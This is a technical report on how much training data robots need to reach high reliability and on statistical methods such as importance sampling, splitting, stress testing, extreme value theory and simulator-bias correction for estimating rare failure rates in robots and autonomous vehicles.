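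Novikov calculates the best mix of examples for a small case in which the system meets four kinds of situation, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. Ten random examples leave an average of 6.8% of encounters unhandled, compared with 4.0% for the best mix of ten, which includes more of the rare kinds. With only five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest kind. The calculation treats every failure as equally bad, which is reasonable for dropped parcels but not if the rarest kind of situation is a child running into the road.

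The march of nines holds exactly for a closed set of equally common situations, where each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of new examples. Public roads produce an open-ended range of situations, some far rarer than others, and Karpathy was giving only a rough impression of effort, so his account offers little guidance on how much data to collect.

### Reading the curves at 99.99%

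Most of these curves come from robots that succeed between about 30% and 90% of the time. A factory that needs 99.99% success has to extrapolate them from a failure rate of about 10% to one of 0.01%, where effects too small to see in the experiments could determine the result.

If one loose peg in a thousand were slightly bent and wouldn't fit whatever the robot did, the failure rate at 2,000 demonstrations would rise from 14.2% to about 14.3%, a difference too small to detect in a few hundred trials. But the failure rate could never fall below 0.1%, so 99.99% success would be impossible. Worn fingertips, blind spots and mistakes in the demonstrations could also set a lower limit on the failure rate. The curve can also steepen if the robot runs out of new situations to learn, as may have happened with the simulated robot hand.

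Measuring the curve at that level is hardly practical with physical robots either. At one failure in 10,000, it would take about 960,000 trials per point on the graph to see the 96 failures needed for a 20% margin of error. That many trials can be run in simulation but not in a laboratory with a few arms.

Some well-known scaling curves measure prediction error rather than failures. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation and reports a power law linking the amount of training data to the error in predicting the next action. More data also raised success rates on real robots, to as much as 99% in some cases, but the fitted law doesn't show how much data each further cut in the failure rate would take. Lower prediction error may not mean fewer failures. In the NVIDIA study, prediction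 error kept falling long after the simulated car had stopped driving any better.

In that study, Naumann and colleagues also made a rare check on extrapolation. They fitted curves to results from up to 2,048 hours of data and used them to estimate how much data the controller would need to reach the accuracy it later achieved with 8,192 hours.

| Manoeuvre | Estimated hours | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
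| All driving | 4,793 | 8,192 |
| Lane keeping | 4,931 | 8,192 |
| Lane changes | 10,000 | 8,192 |
| Turns | 2,789 | 8,192 |

The estimate for turns was too low by a factor of almost three after only two doublings of the data. Going from 90% to 99.99% success with the loose peg would take about fourteen doublings.

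## Can practice on the robot, pretraining or synthetic data reduce that cost?

Robots that only copy demonstrations have needed the most data so far. Developers can also let the robot practise, train it on other data first, or generate examples by computer. All of these reduce the number of demonstrations a person has to record, but they require other resources.

### Why copying stalls

Copying errors compound because demonstrations rarely show a recovery. Suppose a controller departs from the expert's behaviour with probability ε at each step, and is then lost for the rest of the task. Over a task of H steps, the average number of steps it spends off course is about

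ε × H² / 2

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps (20 seconds at 50 commands a second), this comes to about 50 steps, compared with 0.1 if the robot could recover immediately. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can avoid growth with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert during training.

Robot movements can be even harder to copy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions vary continuously, as joint angles do, errors can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a physically stable system. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of states avoid this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the controller choose several movements at a time,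 and exploring beyond the expert's usual path when recording demonstrations.

*Practice Is Not Free* describes a simple case of this problem with a hobby arm. The arm's controller for placing a cube worked when run alone but failed all five times in continuous operation. Every demonstration had started from the same home pose, while each new attempt started wherever the last one had ended. Sending the arm home between attempts fixed this.

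### Corrections during the robot's own runs

A more general remedy is to have a person watch the robot work and take over when it is about to fail. Adding recordings of these interventions to the training data provides examples of states that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested this on two-armed robots with five tasks, including folding T-shirts and packing phones into boxes. Controllers trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average, and corrections raised the average to 81.0%. Using more robots to collect corrections then gave no further improvement on two tasks and lowered success on a third, possibly because people could not watch so many robots closely.

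The skill of the human operators may also have set a limit. Six operators doing the same tasks by remote control succeeded just under 81% of the time. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add in *π*0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, that taking over disrupts the robot's run and that even experts correct it inconsistently. They think corrections work well for removing large mistakes but do little for finer points such as speed.

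### Reinforcement learning on the real robot

Reinforcement learning also uses the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones. In Amin and colleagues' method, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an attempt goes sufficiently better after an action than the value function predicted, the action is labeled "positive". Otherwise it is labeled "negative". The controller trains on all the recordings with these labels. In use, it is given the "positive" label as an input so that it produces actions of that kind.

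HIL-SERL, an influential earlier system introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combined practice with human corrections. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report that it achieved perfect success rates on varied tasks, but note that most of the tasks were short and that the robot's movements were restricted.

HIL-SERL did less well in a later comparison. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), it averaged 58.0% success on five tasks after 81 minutes of training, and a person controlled the robot for 47% of the steps. The paper's own method reached 82.5% in 63 minutes, with a person in control for 32% of the steps.

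Other researchers have automated part of the supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a single demonstration and automatic interventions, and needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

Lei and colleagues report the cost of each stage of training, averaged over their tasks.

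| Stage | Data per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 115 demonstrations, 1.8 hours | 67.8% |
| Practice in batches, with retraining after each | 566 attempts, 6.5 hours | 91.8% |
| Further practice with frequent updates | 434 attempts, 5.6 hours | 100% |

The first round of practice cut the failure rate from 32.2% to 8.2%. With a data exponent of 0.5, achieving the same cut with demonstrations alone would have taken about 15 times as many demonstrations, or roughly 1,800, and 28 hours of a person's time. Practice therefore took much less effort at this level of reliability. The final 100% success rate was measured over only 50 trials for most tasks, so a failure rate of several percent remains possible.

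Amin and colleagues roughly halved the failure rate on their hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding varied laundry. They also tried to remove one mistake, folding a single orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. At up to 200 seconds per attempt, those rounds could have taken up to 67 robot-hours.

Several robots can share the practice. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for eight tasks on 16 robots for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. On tasks lasting three to five minutes, it scored 0.91 on a scale that gives credit for each completed step. A controller trained on demonstrations alone scored 0.68, and one trained with a method based on corrections scored 0.73.

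Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* that practising many varied tasks also improved a robot's success on tasks it had not practised. The benefit grew with the number and variety of practice tasks, and it was larger when the robot learned to judge its actions than when it only copied its own successes. A company with hundreds of similar tasks might therefore not have to pay for practice on each one.

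### What practice costs

Most of a practice session may produce no data. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than its human operators. Only 15 minutes of the two-hour training session produced robot data, and resets and other overhead took up the rest.

The hobby arm spent about a quarter of its time returning home and checking results, and another 20% to 26% on failed attempts. Each success required 2 to 10 seconds of a person's time and about 7,700 degrees of joint movement, or 21 full turns, which the researchers use as a rough measure of wear.

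The need for supervision usually falls as the robot improves. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the share of practice under human control fell from 15–20% early in training to at most 3% near the end. But someone still has to put the objects back, and Lei and colleagues and Amin and colleagues both name these resets as a remaining obstacle.

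Practice also has a limit that money can't remove. Developers can let a robot learn by repeatedly dropping parcels, but not by hitting people. For dangerous failures, they have to use dummies, near misses or simulation.

### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large and varied collection of recordings before training it on data from the task. If the network has already learned to recognise objects and predict useful movements, it has less to learn from the task data.

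GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026, was pretrained on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore at work and at home, with no robot data. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each new task. Its earlier model, GEN-0, averaged 64% success with pretraining and 19% without it, while GEN-1 averaged 99% on the same tasks. The GEN-0 comparison better shows what pretraining adds, because GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning and other new techniques.

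Generalist reports that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data. If pretraining cuts the data needed by a factor s without changing the data exponent a, then

nines gained = a × log₁₀(s)

With a = 0.5, a tenfold saving in task data adds half a nine of reliability, and the next full nine still takes 100 times as much task data. Pretraining would help far more if it also raised the exponent, but GEN-0's scaling law describes prediction errors, so we can't tell from it whether pretraining does. Generalist AI reached GEN-0's highest success rates by combining pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data, so pretraining had not removed the need for task data.

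Half a million hours is about 250 years of full-time work for one person. A company can spread that labor over every task and every robot it sells. Pretraining may also help skills transfer from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a new robot folded laundry even though the training data contained no recordings of that robot folding laundry.

### Learning from a fleet's failures

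Once robots are at work, their failures show which situations need more training examples. *Learning from Fleet Experience* automates the choice of examples. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recordings from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The controller then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. People only have to label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

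This raised average success on the five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3%. With 16 robots packing phones, turning off the search for similar moments, which chose the examples, lowered success from 86.7% to 64.2%. The largest run used 96 robots and raised success at phone packing from 79.2% to 98.3%, a gain of slightly more than one nine.

That run took 660 robot-hours and 9,834 attempts in a single working day. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. Human work was probably the larger burden, since operators had to label and reset about 24 attempts a minute.

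As the robots improve, they produce fewer failures to learn from. At the starting failure rate, 9,834 attempts would produce about 2,050 failures. At the final rate, they would produce about 160, and with another nine of reliability, only 16. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so collecting the same number of failures takes ten times as many attempts. The blogger at It Can Think doubts the value of deployment data partly for this reason, and adds that a working robot seldom explores a failure thoroughly enough to show how to fix it.

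The next table applies this arithmetic to a fleet of 1,000 robots that run without pause, for 8.76 million hours a year in total.

| Failures per robot-hour | Failures a year in a fleet of 1,000 | Robots needed for 1,000 failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (99.9% success at 300 cycles an hour) | 2.6 million | 1 |
| 0.003 (99.999% success) | 26,000 | 38 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 876 | 1,140 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9 | 114,000 |
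| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1.1 million |

Fleets produce plenty of data on dropped parcels but almost none on injuries. At one failure per million hours, the owner has about nine cases a year, and if failures have a long tail of causes, each case may have a different one. It would also be hard to tell whether retraining had worked, because even without any improvement there would be a 6% chance of four or fewer failures the following year. Near misses are more common and can supply more examples, provided that they have the same causes as the accidents.

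### Simulated and generated data

A simulator calculates how objects would move and what the robot's cameras would show. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and nobody has to reset the scenes by hand. *Practice Is Not Free* cites work in which controllers trained on highly varied simulated scenes worked on a real robot without further training.

Simulation greatly reduces the time needed to collect examples, but it doesn't necessarily change how many the robot needs. In *Res-HIL* (2026), collecting 100 demonstrations of putting a peg in a hole took about 30 minutes. At that pace, the 25 million demonstrations that Xu and colleagues' curve gives for 90% success with the tight peg would take one person about 60 years of full-time work. If 10,000 simulated robots each produced a demonstration every 20 seconds, they would finish in 14 hours. But the same curve gives 5 trillion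 demonstrations for 99% success, which would take the simulated robots about 300 years.

A learned world model does a similar job without hand-written physics. It is a network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after a given action, so a controller can practise on its predictions. Those predictions are least trustworthy for events that the recordings hardly contain, such as rare accidents.

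Contact between objects is also hard to simulate. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) combines a world model with real practice for a 16-joint robot hand. It points out that tiny differences in an object's position, the timing of the fingers or the start of a slip can decide the outcome, and concludes that accurate simulation reduces the practice needed on a real robot but doesn't replace it.

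Synthetic data could be most useful alongside a fleet. Engineers could rebuild each of the nine failures a year in a simulator and vary the lighting, the speeds and the positions of people thousands of times without anyone getting hurt. The value of this practice depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces those cases, and it covers only failures that have happened or that an engineer has thought of.

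### More data or more engineering?

Roboticists disagree about whether all this data will be enough. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robotics has a "100,000-year data gap", which is about how long a person would need to read the text used to train large language models. He proposes using conventional engineering, such as geometric models and motion planning, to make robots useful enough to sell. The robots could then collect the missing data while they work.

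Generalist AI took nearly the opposite view in the same year, saying that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It was then adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week. A literal 100,000 years is 876 million hours, which would take about 1,700 years to collect at that pace, or about 11 years if the pace doubled every year. The disagreement is partly about how long such growth can last and partly about whether the comparison makes sense at all, since an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects teach different things, and a robot that packs phones doesn't need the full range of knowledge on the internet.

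Researchers also disagree about how to design the controller. On the podcast page for Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence favour a single network that turns camera images into actions, rather than a chain of separately engineered parts. Physical Intelligence is built on that approach, just as Goldberg co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots.

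The evidence favours different methods for different jobs. Most of the recent progress with laundry has come from learned controllers, and laundry takes too many shapes for engineers to write a rule for each. In a factory cell, a simple rule can help more than a large dataset, as when a five-second return to the home pose stopped the hobby arm's repeated failure. Goldberg's argument is strongest for failures that injure people, because even a large fleet would produce too few of them to learn from.

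## How can failures too rare to wait for be measured?

A fleet also sees too few injuries to measure how often they happen, but simulators can run a robot far more often than a fleet can. In plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, testers draw the traffic, lighting or object positions at random, as often as each occurs in the operating domain, and count the failures. If the failure probability is p per run, they need about

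N ≈ 1 / (p × ε²)

runs, where ε is the standard error (the typical size of the random error) as a share of p. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure to within 10% takes 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures.

If each run takes a second, 1,000 processors finish 100 million runs in 28 hours. Realistic simulations of commercial software are slower. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 simulated runs of an automated truck took 26 hours. At that pace, 100 million runs would take 150 years. Several methods need far fewer runs, though their results still depend on how well the simulator matches reality.

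### Importance sampling

Suppose a single random disturbance X, such as the error in a robot's estimate of an object's position, decides whether the robot fails. X follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot fails when X exceeds 4.75. The true failure probability is then 1.02 in a million.

Importance sampling draws hard cases more often and then corrects for having done so. The tester moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to 4.75, so that about half the runs fail. Each failure then counts as a small fraction of a failure, called its weight:

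weight = probability of x in nature / probability of x in the test = e^(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

A disturbance of 4.75 is 79,000 times more likely in the test than in nature, so it counts as 1/79,000 of a failure. A disturbance of 5.5 is 2.8 million times more likely, so it counts as 1/2,800,000. The tester adds up these fractions for all the failures and divides by the number of runs, including those that succeeded. Reaching a standard error of 10% now takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

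In theory, one run could be enough, because if the tester drew only failures, in their natural proportions, each run's weight would exactly equal the failure probability. But drawing runs this way would require already knowing that probability, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*.

### The failures nobody samples

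Now suppose the robot also fails when X is below −4.75. The true failure probability doubles to 2.03 in a million. A tester who doesn't know about the second region samples around 4.75 as before and reports 1.02 in a million, with a standard error of 10%. The estimate is half the true value, and the tester can't detect this from the standard error.

The method is still mathematically unbiased. A disturbance below −4.75 would occur about once in 10²¹ runs of this test and would carry a weight of at least 500 trillion, which would make the average correct over an endless series of tests. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) states the formal condition that every failure that can occur in nature must have some chance of occurring in the test. The example meets this condition, but any test small enough to run in practice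 would still give the wrong answer.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of language models, and uses importance sampling only to check an estimate that rests on different assumptions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs. But standard bounds of this kind require an upper limit on the weights, and the weights in the two-region example have none.

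A tester who knows about both regions can sample half the runs around each and get the right total, still with about 540 runs. The usual protection against unknown regions is to draw some of the runs from the natural distribution. If a tenth of the runs are natural, it takes 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of hitting an unknown region whose probability is one in a million. If all of them are natural, it takes 3 million, the same as the failure-free test. Importance sampling can therefore measure a known kind of failure with few runs, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to rule out an unknown one.

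### From one disturbance to real traffic

A traffic scene involves hundreds of variables, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations are dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues searched for them with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous 1%, shifts the sampling towards similar cases, and repeats. They tested two learned driving controllers among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of motorway in California. The sampling shifted towards scenes in which other vehicles boxed in the test car and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

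Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events per run as plain simulation, not counting the runs needed to learn where to sample. For the controller without cameras, learning took 500,000 runs and the estimate took another 100,000. At the strictest danger threshold, 600,000 plain runs would have given a more precise estimate. For the camera-based controller, learning took only 20,000 runs, and importance sampling was more efficient than plain simulation even with those runs counted.

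Long simulations also make the estimate unstable, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the test makes events 10% more likely at each of 100 steps, the whole run becomes about 14,000 times as likely. Small differences between runs grow in the same way, until a few runs carry nearly all the weight.

Feng and colleagues avoided much of this by leaving the traffic natural most of the time. They trained a neural network to control when a nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move, and with what probability. Unaltered steps have a weight of 1. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, which meant discarding 99.8% of the steps in the basic motorway experiment.

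| Test | Plain runs needed | Runs needed with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a motorway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

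All these figures are for estimating the crash rate to within 30%. The trained traffic also worked on a second driving controller without retraining, so developers may be able to train it once and reuse it for many tests.

In an earlier version of the training, the simulated traffic learned to cause more and more crashes, but the weighted crash rate came out too low, as in the example with two regions. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had also done 234 million plain runs of the same scenario. Few developers could do that many runs with realistic software.

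*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for whole trips through a town. At each moment, the software scores every nearby vehicle's possible moves by how often human drivers make them and how likely they are to cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle behave dangerously more often. To estimate the chance of a crash, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. Situations that are easy for a person but confusing for the controller therefore occur only at their natural rate.

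The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 simulated laps gave an estimated crash rate of one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The software received the true positions of all other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. The laps also exposed a fault that a list of standard scenarios could easily miss. When another car edged into a roundabout at one particular position relative to Autoware's car, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck.

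This result is a weak test of the method's speed, because a car that crashes every 330 miles would crash 100 times in 33,000 miles of plain simulation. A car as safe as a human driver would take 33 million miles to crash 100 times, so a faster method would be much more valuable there.

### Robot arms and legs

Research on robot arms has needed these methods less because failures are still common enough to count. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes simulated pick-and-place tasks using eight variables, including friction, weight and the number of obstacles, and concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure. The resulting map can show an engineer that, for example, heavy and slippery objects cause failures. To calculate a failure rate from it, the engineer would also need to know how often such objects arrive in a particular warehouse.

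The four-legged robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, which is closer to the rare failures that matter for safety. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs, and 50 runs on the physical robot would have only a 2% chance of including any. The paper therefore uses importance sampling and spreads a share of the runs over all scenarios so that each has some chance of being tested.

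### Splitting

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, doesn't require a good guess about where the failures are. It needs a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, and a series of danger levels leading up to failure. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that this turns one rare event into a product of more frequent ones:

P(failure) = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2 from level 1) × … × P(failure from the last level)

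In the example with one region, the levels could be 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. A tenth of all runs exceed the first level, and a tenth of the runs that exceed each level also exceed the next, so one run in a million (0.1⁶) exceeds all six.

The tester starts with a few thousand random runs and keeps the 10% that pass the first level. The tester then replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of those runs, rejecting any copy that falls back below the level, and repeats the procedure for each subsequent level. If the copies were independent, a 10% standard error would take about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,000 in total. The true number is higher because copies resemble their originals. Splitting still needs far fewer runs than plain simulation, but many more than importance sampling around the right value.

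If the tester measures danger by the absolute value of X, splitting finds both failure regions. Splitting does badly when failures give no warning. Suppose the tester measures danger by closeness to other vehicles, and the steering software sometimes freezes on an empty road. The early rounds would discard the runs on empty roads, including those in which the software would freeze.

Companies already use splitting, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about testing methods. The practitioners named scenarios with many variables as a key limitation. The cross-entropy method's estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions, as *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines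 splitting with importance sampling to handle many variables and several failure regions. It reports accurate estimates in numerical examples with failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, none as rare as the one-in-a-million example.

### Searching for failures without measuring them

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely ways to make a system fail. A second learning program, the opponent, earns a higher reward for causing failures with plausible disturbances. In Warner and colleagues' experiment, a vehicle cut in front of a simulated truck while the opponent added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The opponent lost points if the two didn't collide, and lost more the farther apart they stayed.

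Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while 94.6% of 300 runs with the trained opponent ended in one. That percentage measures the opponent's skill, not the truck's failure rate. The 2,000 collision-free runs show, at 95% confidence, that the truck collides in fewer than about 0.15% of such encounters, and the stress test does not narrow this range. Warner and colleagues also used an upper limit on sensor error instead of measured errors, so even a correctly weighted result would describe a sensor that only just met its specification.

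Most of the collisions followed a similar pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. A large number of failures can therefore include few distinct ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* mentions a set of 52 scenarios in which only four were distinct, because the rest differed only in objects that didn't affect the car.

Warner and colleagues' second method repeatedly trained a generator of disturbances on the most dangerous 30% of its own attempts. The generator caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved errors that were much more likely to occur. To avoid four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. The planner caused the other five. Finding each collision cost about 50 cents in computing time, compared with 2 cents for stress testing. Both methods are cheap ways to find failures to fix, but the developer still has to estimate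 how often they happen.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Developers can also use the near misses that a real fleet records. To do this, they need to measure a safety margin. One common choice is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. A 15-metre gap that closes at 10 metres per second gives 1.5 seconds. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. For a robot arm, the margin might be how much harder it grips an object than it needs to.

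Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records. Its main result for this purpose is that beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold, the tails of most common distributions follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(shortfall greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

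The shortfall y is how far the margin drops below the threshold, σ sets the scale, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses per million miles, each with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. The time to collision falls short of that threshold by 0.2 seconds on average, and a crash is a shortfall of the full 1.5 seconds. With ξ = 0, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is e^(−7.5), or about one in 1,800, which gives 0.55 crashes per million miles. A million miles of driving would often include no crashes, but the developer could still fit the curve to the 1,000 near misses.

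The result depends heavily on the shape of the tail. With 1,000 near misses, the 95% margin of error on ξ is about ±0.06.

| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.06 | 1.5 |

The predictions differ by a factor of 15, even though all three curves fit the near misses acceptably. With ξ = −0.2, the curve would end at a time to collision of 0.3 seconds, so the predicted crash rate would be exactly zero, which is not credible. Before using its curve to predict serious collisions, the fleet could test it on minor ones, which are common enough to count and compare with the prediction.

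### When crashes have other causes

Extrapolating from near misses, like training on them, works only if they have the same causes as crashes. This is plausible when a car brakes a little late for merging traffic, since braking even later would cause a crash, but much less plausible when the car doesn't notice a hazard at all.

Suppose the same fleet also overlooks a pedestrian once every million miles and hits them without braking. The crash rate rises from 0.55 to 1.55 per million miles, but the 1,000 near misses stay the same. More data on merging would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

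Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware show that a good margin in one situation can be a poor guide to safety in another. When a simulated pedestrian used a crosswalk, the car never came closer than 4.48 metres in 150 runs. Extrapolating from those margins would suggest that it almost never hits pedestrians. When pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of the test cases. Liu and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult cases, so 79% isn't a rate for ordinary traffic.

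Developers should therefore sort near misses by cause and fit a separate curve to each group, although this leaves fewer cases for each curve. A cause that produces crashes but hardly any near misses has to be measured in some other way.

### Kinds of situation not yet seen

Some situations are in neither the simulator nor the fleet's records, but there is a way to estimate how often something new will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. If a log contains N situations sorted into kinds, and n₁ of those kinds occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

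chance that the next situation is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

If we remove one situation from the log at random, its kind is missing from the rest of the log only if that kind occurred exactly once. The chance of picking such a situation is n₁/N. Likewise, the chance that the next situation on the road is of a kind missing from the whole log is about n₁/N.

In the long-tail model with α = 2, a log of 10,000 situations would contain about 69 kinds seen only once. The estimate is then 0.69%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, and it matches the share of unseen situations in that model. The developer can make this estimate without knowing α or even that the tail follows a power law.

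The same calculation shows how much a round of repairs can achieve. Suppose a robot has failed 40 times, and ten of those failures had causes that occurred only once. About a quarter of future failures will have causes nobody has seen yet, so fixing every known cause perfectly would reduce the failure rate to about a quarter of its old value. If all 40 failures had had different causes, the estimate would be 100%, and fixing all of them would hardly help.

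How many situations count as new depends on how finely the engineers sort them into kinds. Few are new if "pedestrian" is one kind, but nearly all are if "pedestrian with a green umbrella beside a parked van" is a kind. Ideally, engineers would group two situations together if the controller handles them in the same way, but this is hard to establish with a neural network.

A new situation isn't necessarily dangerous. If the controller copes safely with 99% of new kinds, a 0.69% chance of meeting one adds only about 0.007% to its rate of dangerous failures. But the 99% figure would need evidence from situations the developers haven't already used for training. A small log also can't support a claim about very rare surprises, because a single kind seen once among 10,000 situations already gives an estimate of one in 10,000. Like a failure rate, the estimate holds only within the operating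 domain where the log was recorded. A fleet that has driven only in Phoenix may have very few kinds in its log that appear only once, yet still meet a new kind in its first hour of snow.

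## When can simulated trials count as evidence about the real robot?

Simulation methods for rare failures measure how often a robot fails in the simulator. The real failure rate can differ if the simulator gets the physics or camera images wrong, makes people and other vehicles behave unrealistically, or presents realistic situations in the wrong proportions.

A simulator's physics and images usually matter most for a robot arm's average success, because almost every trial involves seeing an object and touching it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, textures and friction among the common mismatches. For a driverless car, the behaviour of other road users probably matters at least as much.

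A simulator that presents situations in the wrong proportions can distort the failure rate while barely changing the average success rate. Suppose a warehouse robot fails on 0.1% of intact boxes and 20% of crushed ones. One box in 100 is crushed in the warehouse, but only one in 1,000 is crushed in the simulator. The robot succeeds 99.70% of the time in the warehouse and 99.88% in the simulator, so its real failure rate is about 2.5 times the simulated one. Resetting the scene before every trial has a similar effect. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) avoids this by simulating factory jobs one after another without resets.

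All three errors matter more as failures become rarer. A simulated success rate that is off by one percentage point is good enough for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. For a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time, the same error is ten times the failure rate. A simulator can also leave out a cause of failure. If its gripper pads never wear, no simulated robot will drop a part because of worn pads.

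### Correcting the bias with paired trials

A tester can measure a simulator's bias by running some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in the simulator, with the same object in the same position. The tester then uses these pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated runs:

estimated success rate = success rate in the large simulated set + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

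Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 91 times in the simulator and 84 times in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 7 percentage points in these trials, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 83%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method for any predictions that researchers can generate in large numbers and check against a few real measurements.

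The correction works even if the simulator is wrong on average, but it saves real trials only if the simulator predicts *which* trials will fail. Let ρ be the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With n real trials and N simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is about

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

where σ² is the variance of the real results. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same formula to opinion research. It assumes that the tester has scaled the simulated results to fit the real ones as well as possible. When N is very large, the second term vanishes and the number of real trials falls by the factor 1 − ρ².

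| Correlation ρ | Real trials still needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

When ρ = 0.7, combining 100 real trials with 1,000 simulated runs is worth about 179 real trials. Unlimited simulation would raise that only to 196. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that this kind of formula predicts the saving well, except when there are fewer than about 20 real samples.

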